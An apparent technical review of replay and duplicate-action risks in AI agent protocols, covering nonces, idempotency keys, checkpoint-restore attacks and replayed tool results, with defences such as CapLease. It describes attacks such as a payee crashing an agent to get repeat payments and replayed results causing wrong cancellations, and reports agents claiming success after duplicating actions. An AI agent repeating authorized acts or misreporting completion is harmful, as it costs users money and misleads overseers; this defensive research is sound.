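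Replays succeeded against the simulated ACP server. The researchers had deliberately switched on only part of its signature checking, because ACP makes signatures optional and they considered incomplete checking common in practice. They did not measure how many real ACP systems are configured this way. Full signature checking would have stopped their altered messages but not exact copies, which carry valid signatures. Their main recommendation is to combine CORAL's connection checks with mandatory signatures on every message, but a receiver would still need to remember nonces to catch an exact copy that arrives over a valid connection.

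The paper also states that replay attacks have reached success rates of 66% "in controlled agentic environments". It cites *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kong, Peng and colleagues tested whether groups of agents would accept fraudulent web links, such as a misspelled address or a false name hidden in a longer one. They tried 11 types of link against three defences and against no defence, ten times each. On average, 66.1% of the attempts succeeded. That figure measures how easily a link fools an agent, so it is not evidence about replay.

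### Whether protocols should leave replay to applications

Leaving replay protection out of A2A and MCP is defensible. Encrypted connections already keep outsiders from recording messages, a repeated message does more harm in some applications than in others, and servers are harder to run if they have to remember nonces.

The argument that encryption already prevents replay is right for two agents that connect directly. Ghosh's models leave out transport security, so the 50 replays that the A2A model accepted do not show that an outsider could replay messages over TLS. The CORAL server also rejected every copy sent from outside a connection, without needing a record of past messages. But this protection depends on who can connect, and CORAL's server admitted strangers. In the MCPS draft, Sharif cites a TapAuth scan of 518 production MCP servers, 41% of which had no authentication. Encryption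 also doesn't cover messages beyond a gateway or in storage, and the clinical relay had to add its own replay check.

Applications differ in how much replay protection they need. An agent that pays refunds needs to remember every nonce, but this would be wasteful for an agent that answers questions about the weather, which loses nothing if somebody repeats a question. Developers can fail to add a check for repeated nonces even where it matters, as happened with the three x402 payment kits.

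Applications also cannot easily fill the gap alone. B can check a nonce only if A has put one in the message and signed it, and A and B may come from different companies, so they need a common format, which a protocol can define. A 16-byte nonce, two timestamps and a recipient's name would add perhaps only a hundred bytes to a message, and an agent that doesn't need replay protection, such as a weather agent, could ignore them.

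Having to store nonces is a more serious problem for large services. Louck and colleagues describe both A2A and ACP as built for stateless servers, which an operator can add or remove freely because none of them stores anything between requests. If every server has to check a shared record of nonces, that record can fill up, slow down or fail. But the nonce operation took only about a millisecond in the simulated AP2 verifier, and the clinical relay's changes came to only about 80 lines of code. An operator can also limit the check to requests that change something, so that servers that only answer questions stay stateless.

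On this evidence, a protocol should probably require the signed fields in every message and the check for every request with lasting effects. It should also specify how long to keep a nonce and what to do after a restart, since neither MCPS nor agentmesh fully covers these points. An epoch can remain optional, because agents whose messages expire within minutes gain little from it.

Making the whole package optional is riskier, as MCPS shows. The two sides agree in their opening messages to use MCPS, and software that does not support it still works. An adversary who can alter those messages could remove the offer. MCPS has both sides sign a summary of the negotiation to detect such changes, but if each side appears to the other to lack MCPS, neither sends the summary. If both also accept unprotected connections, they continue without a nonce check. An agent that makes payments should therefore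 refuse to connect to any party that does not support the check.

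## New messages that repeat an old act

B can apply the combined rule correctly and still pay a refund twice, because the rule compares messages and A can request the same refund in two different messages. Suppose B pays the refund on order 17, but the network loses B's reply. A then treats the request as failed, and its language model writes a new message requesting the same refund.

| Field | First request | Second request |
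|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 4 | 4 |
| Nonce | 8c1f07d2 | 51be90a4 |
| Issue time | 09:00:00 | 09:01:30 |
| Expiry time | 09:05:00 | 09:06:30 |
| Content | Refund $90 on order 17 | Refund $90 on order 17 |

The second message has a valid signature, the current epoch and an unused nonce, and it has not expired, so B accepts it and the customer gets $180. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay, in which an agent carries out an authorized act more times than the user allowed, through messages that are each new and valid. It can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can block B's replies can also cause it.

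This problem predates AI agents. Saltzer, Reed and Clark observe in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that a network can discard the copies it makes, but when an application repeats its own request, the original and the repeat "look like different messages to the communication system", so only the application can recognise them as duplicates. One of their examples is a user who gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again.

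### A key for the act

Ordinary software deals with this through an idempotency key, an identifier that the client chooses once for each act and sends with every attempt at it. The service stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and does nothing else. Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and other payment companies already accept such keys under various names, and Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common format for web requests. Their draft recommends these responses:

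| What arrives | What the service does |
|---|---|
| A new key | Carries out the request |
| A known key, and the first attempt has finished | Responds as it would to a completed request |
| A known key, and the first attempt is still running | Returns a "conflict" error |
| A known key with different content | Returns an error, because the client has reused the key for another act |

To detect the last case, the service can store a fingerprint of the original content.

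A must use a new nonce in every message but the same idempotency key in every message about one refund. The key therefore belongs in the content field c, where A's signature covers it. A could also resend the original message unchanged until it expires. After that, A has to sign a new message, and the key connects it to the old one.

B also has to remember the key for longer than the nonce. It can forget a nonce once the message has expired, but A might ask for the same refund again tomorrow, or next week if somebody restores A from an old backup. Jena and colleagues let each service decide how long to keep keys and require it to publish the policy. They also warn that attackers could guess weak keys and fetch other clients' stored results, and advise services to look up each key together with something that identifies the client.

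### After a lost reply

A conventional program keeps the key in a variable or a file, and its retry code sends the key again. A language model composes each request as new text, and it may leave the key out or make up another one.

Xu and colleagues measured how often models repeat a request when its outcome is uncertain. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The models proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result, and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. These are rates of repeated proposals, not double payments, and proposing a refund again is harmless if the service recognises the repeat.

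Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counted the actions that services actually carried out. The experiments covered nine models and 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. When an acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they first checked whether it had worked. Two weaker models did so in 18%. Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a lookup can resolve. The instruction and the lookup tools probably explain much of the difference from Xu and colleagues' 58%.

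A lookup doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. In that case, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that no strategy based only on looking can avoid this unless there is a limit on how long a request can take. The proof compares two situations:

1. A's first request has vanished. To get the refund paid, A must send another within some time T.
2. A's first request is only slow. It will arrive after T, and by then A will already have sent the second one.

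Until A sends the second request, it sees the same thing in both situations, a timeout and then no sign of a payment. So if A's strategy is to send a second request in the first situation, it will also send one in the second, where both requests take effect.

The signed expiry time provides the limit that Li's services lacked. A can wait until B can no longer accept the first message, then check whether B paid. Li's tests support this approach when the limit is short and known. When every slow request arrived after 90 seconds, a program that made agents wait two minutes before checking got each action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait achieved this in only 84% of runs. But the expiry time covers only the message from A to B. If B's own instruction to the bank is slow, A can still check too early.

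All 123 agents that chose their own waiting time and waited at least a minute before retrying still duplicated the action. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings lag behind events. They counted the lag from the moment of the error, but should have counted it from when the first request would take effect, which they didn't know. The strongest models duplicated the action less often on services with no lookup (13%) than on services with one (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they usually asked a human.

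Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li let every service accept them, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The 490 retries of slow requests show where the remaining duplicates came from:

| What the agent did | Retries | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the same key again | 432 | 0% |
| Sent no key the first time | 56 | 68% |
| Made up a new key for the retry | 2 | 100% |

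Current models seldom change a key that they can still see in their conversation, but they more often omit the key from the first request. The harness, the program that runs the model and sends its requests, can prevent both mistakes by creating the key and attaching it to every attempt.

Li also tested a transport that delivers one request twice, and the strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of those runs. The second delivery is an ordinary replay, so B's nonce check would reject it if both copies carry the same signed message.

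The shop can't rely on A to notice a double payment. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### After a restored checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of an agent's conversation and restore one after a crash, or when an operator wants to try a different approach. If A is restored to a checkpoint from before the refund, it loses its record of the refund and its key, while the customer keeps the money. A then writes a new message requesting the same refund, and B will accept it even if B has a complete record of the messages it has already accepted. Restoring B to an earlier checkpoint instead erases part of that record.

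*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a payee could exploit this. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob runs, which sends back a malformed answer that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the transfer, and the agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank detects duplicates by reference number, so it pays another $500. Bob can crash the agent again to get a third payment.

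In tests with a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not. Twenty trials of one model in one framework are too few to estimate how common this is elsewhere, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults in all 12 frameworks they surveyed.

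An agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat a request with different wording and a new reference number. This has been attributed to the way language models generate text. Even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, rounding differences in graphics processors can change the output from run to run. That might account for the different wording, but the reference number can change without it. A conventional program that drew a random number after its checkpoint would also draw a different one after being restored. Careful payment software saves the number before sending the request, and a harness can do the same for an agent, provided that restoring the checkpoint does not erase the saved number.

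A restored agent can also get back an approval that it has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' second attack, a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a malicious employee restores the agent to a point before it used the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. When the server checked only the approval's signature, both attempts succeeded. When it kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Naming the customer in the signed approval would have stopped the employee from switching to another customer, but the server would still need the record to stop a repeat of the original deletion.

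Zheng and colleagues propose a defence that logs every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded answer. If it differs, for example in the recipient, the defence blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. The defence also issues a warning before a call goes out if the call reuses an approval that was already used. The paper does not include a working version, so nobody has measured how often the second model would confuse a retry with a new request, or tested whether an attacker could fool it.

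Agent frameworks differ on whether finished work may run again after a restore. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) reports that CrewAI's documentation rules this out, while developers using LlamaIndex Workflows are told to make earlier steps safe to repeat. In Khan's tests, CrewAI did repeat completed actions. Khan also had several processes resume the same paused task after one human approval, and in 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. When each process had to claim the approval in a shared store before acting, exactly one went ahead in each of ten repetitions.

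AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets developers choose whether each step of a long-running program runs again if it is interrupted. By default, it does. For actions such as charging a card, AWS recommends an at-most-once setting, which avoids charging the card twice but may result in a lost payment.

### Replaying an authorization inside a new request

The rewound agent sends a new request based on an old authorization. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* treats the two as separately replayable and gives each its own nonce. In the paper's healthcare chain, each agent signs a new request to the next, while a single authorization is passed along the whole chain. If the hospital's agent signs a second request around an authorization that the insurer has already used, the request is new, but the insurer still refuses it because it finds the authorization's nonce in a second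 memory kept for authorizations.

The prototype rejected all 100 replayed requests and all 100 replayed authorizations. It missed only one of 15 kinds of attack, in which an agent added a permission to those it passed on. The study did not test simultaneous copies. Restarting an agent also empties both memories.

In the shop, a manager's system could issue a signed approval for the refund, which A would attach to its request. If A writes the request again with the same approval, B refuses it. But if A asks the manager's system again and gets a new approval with a new nonce, B has two valid approvals for one decision. Xu and colleagues found this gap in SUDP, an existing design that issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. SUDP rejected every second use of a grant, but allowed every repeat for which the agent had obtained a new grant.

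Their own design, CapLease, counts uses of the user's decision instead of uses of any particular document. It identifies an authorization by three things:

α = (σ, u, b)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| σ | The action: who authorized it, the operation, all its details and its target | The manager's refund of $90 on order 17 |
| u | The event in which the user confirmed it (e with a subscript in the paper) | The manager's click at 08:58 |
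| b | How many times the agent may do it | 1 |

The identity doesn't include the agent or the session, so handing the job to another agent doesn't create a second refund. The authorization service keeps a permanent record, called a ledger, that allows only one entry for each combination of σ and u. If A asks for approval again based on the same click, the service returns the existing entry.

Each permitted use goes through three states:

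| State | What has happened | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The user has confirmed the act and nobody has started it | An agent can still start it |
| Prepared | One agent has claimed this use, and the ledger has fixed an idempotency key for it | Recovery sends the request again with the same key |
| Committed | The service has returned a receipt with that key | The ledger refuses any further attempt |

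The step from Issued to Prepared is atomic, so two agents cannot both claim the same use. The ledger computes the key by hashing its own record number, the number of the use and the name of the tool. The model does not influence the key, and a restored agent gets the same key as before.

The bank also has to honour the key. Suppose the bank pays the refund and the agent crashes before the receipt arrives. The ledger still shows "Prepared", and nothing in it reveals whether the money has moved. If the bank recognises the key, recovery can safely repeat the request. If the bank ignores it, repeating the request may pay twice and giving up may leave the customer unpaid. Xu and colleagues write the guarantee as a chain:

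effects ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

The ledger enforces the second and third inequalities, but the first depends on the service. A service that honoured keys never acted twice in 12,000 runs in which processes were killed and restarted, while one that ignored keys produced duplicates.

CapLease sends the agent a signed document describing its authorization. Xu and colleagues also built a version that keeps everything on the server and gives the agent only a reference to the ledger entry. This version prevented repeats equally well, so the protection comes from the ledger, not the signed document. Neither version protects against someone restoring the ledger from an old backup, which would make spent approvals valid again, just as restoring B makes old messages valid again.

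### Old results that lead to new requests

A can also write a wrong request because someone has replayed a message to it. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do when a genuine tool result from an earlier task is replayed in a later one. In one example, an agent checks the status of order 1837. Later, when it is supposed to cancel order 2941, it receives the old result again and cancels 1837 instead. The cancellation request is new, so a receiver that checks nonces, epochs and expiry times accepts it.

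They tested eight models in three frameworks and seven kinds of work, such as e-mail, banking and file sharing. On average, 64.9% of the trials ended with something wrong in the simulated systems. Individual models averaged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the choice of framework made little difference. The instructions may have inflated these rates. In the e-mail case that the paper prints in full, the user tells the agent that it may act on an approval already visible in the session if the new check is still running. An agent that took this literally would use the old result.

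Results about the right object can be just as dangerous. When Zhi and colleagues replayed an approval for a file that the agent had already shared, most combinations of model and framework shared it again in every trial. Telling a model plainly that somebody had revoked the earlier approval cut errors from 100% to 20% in one set of trials. To eliminate them, the researchers had to put checks in the gateway between the agent and its tools:

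| Defence | Rule | Where it stops the error | What the rule alone could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call binding | The agent receives a result only if it answers a call that the agent is waiting for | Before the agent sees the result | A result that goes out of date between arriving and being used |
| One-time ticket | Every action that changes something needs an unused ticket from the current session | When the agent acts | An unused ticket from before the situation changed |
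| World-state epoch | Each object has a number that rises when its state changes, and the result must carry the current number | When the agent acts | An up-to-date result about the wrong object |

All three defences reduced errors to zero in tests with GPT-5.5 and one framework, without blocking legitimate actions. The last column follows from the rules, since the tests did not separate the defences in this way. In the tests, the epoch check stopped results about the wrong file, although it is unclear from the stated rule why it would if that file had not changed. Combining call binding with world-state epochs is probably safest, since each covers cases the other misses.

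A simpler check only compares the object in the result with the object of the current task. It stopped mix-ups between files but did not stop any duplicates, because in a duplicate the two objects are the same.

A world-state epoch belongs to an object such as order 17, whereas the authority epochs described earlier belong to an agent's permissions. It also increases when the agent completes an action, so it can be used to detect a repeat.

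### When two requests are the same act

Suppose order 17 contained two lamps at $90 each and both arrived broken. B must pay two refunds, even though the requests for them may be identical apart from their nonces and times. But if A asks twice for the refund on one lamp, B must pay only once. B cannot tell which case applies from the words "refund $90 on order 17" alone.

Several designs compute the idempotency key from the request, so that the model doesn't have to remember it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's name, the type of action, the content and a time bucket, the interval in which the request falls. The bucket lets the agent repeat an action later, but its boundaries are arbitrary. If buckets last w seconds and a retry comes d seconds after the first attempt, where d < w, the chance that a boundary falls between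 them is d / w. Suppose the agent is issuing a refund and the buckets last five minutes. A retry after 30 seconds has a 10% chance of getting a new key, in which case the customer is paid twice. If the agent instead issues a genuine second refund one minute after the first, there is an 80% chance that it gets the same key and the customer doesn't receive it.

AWS recommends hashing a workflow identifier, the task type and the content. The hash distinguishes the two lamps if each has its own workflow, but the method fails if one workflow handles both or if a restarted agent begins a new workflow for the same lamp.

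Hashing also requires the content to match exactly, but a model may write "$90" the first time and "90.00 USD" the second. For requests with parts that always change, AWS lets developers choose which fields to compare. Xu and colleagues go further and convert each request to a standard form before comparing. They tested this on 324 pairs of requests with the same effect and 324 with different effects. Without the conversion, 45 of the equivalent pairs (13.9%) looked different. With it, three did (0.9%), and none of the pairs with different effects looked the same. But a standard form can't show whether a customer is owed the same thing twice.

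Zheng and colleagues' proposed defence has the same limit. If A requests a refund for the second lamp after a restore, the model that compares requests could treat this one as equivalent to the first and return the old receipt.

CapLease uses the confirmation event u to tell the lamps apart. If the manager clicks once for each lamp, the ledger holds two entries with the same σ and different values of u, and each allows one payment. A single click can also authorize two refunds, with b = 2. The design therefore depends on the manager clicking the right number of times. Suppose A loses B's reply and asks the manager to approve the refund again. If the manager assumes that the first attempt failed and clicks a second time, the ledger records a new decision and B pays again. Xu and colleagues require a repeated request for the same confirmation to return the original event, but something still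 has to recognize that the request is a repeat. The approval screen could help by showing earlier refunds on the order and whether they went through.

Many agents issue refunds without a human click for each one. In that case, the shop can tie the key to another event outside the model, such as the return of a damaged item. If the warehouse records the lamps as returns 301 and 302, the key for each refund can be a hash of the shop's name and the return number. A restored agent finds the same numbers in the warehouse records and computes the same keys. This is probably more reliable than any comparison of wording, but it requires somebody to create exactly one record for each thing the customer is owed.

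B can also use a world-state epoch by requiring each refund request to include the order's current version, which B raises in the same atomic step as accepting a refund. Suppose B accepts a refund on order 17 at version 3. If an agent restored from an old checkpoint requests the same refund against version 3, B refuses because the order is now at version 4. If a slow request and its retry both include version 3, B accepts whichever arrives first and refuses the other, a case that a simple lookup does not handle. To refund the second lamp, A reads the order again, sees one refund on it, and signs a request against version 4, which B pays. Two genuine refund requests sent at the same moment would conflict, and A would have to sign one of them again. The version number does not prevent a duplicate refund if A reads the updated order and wrongly concludes that the customer is still owed money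 for the first lamp.
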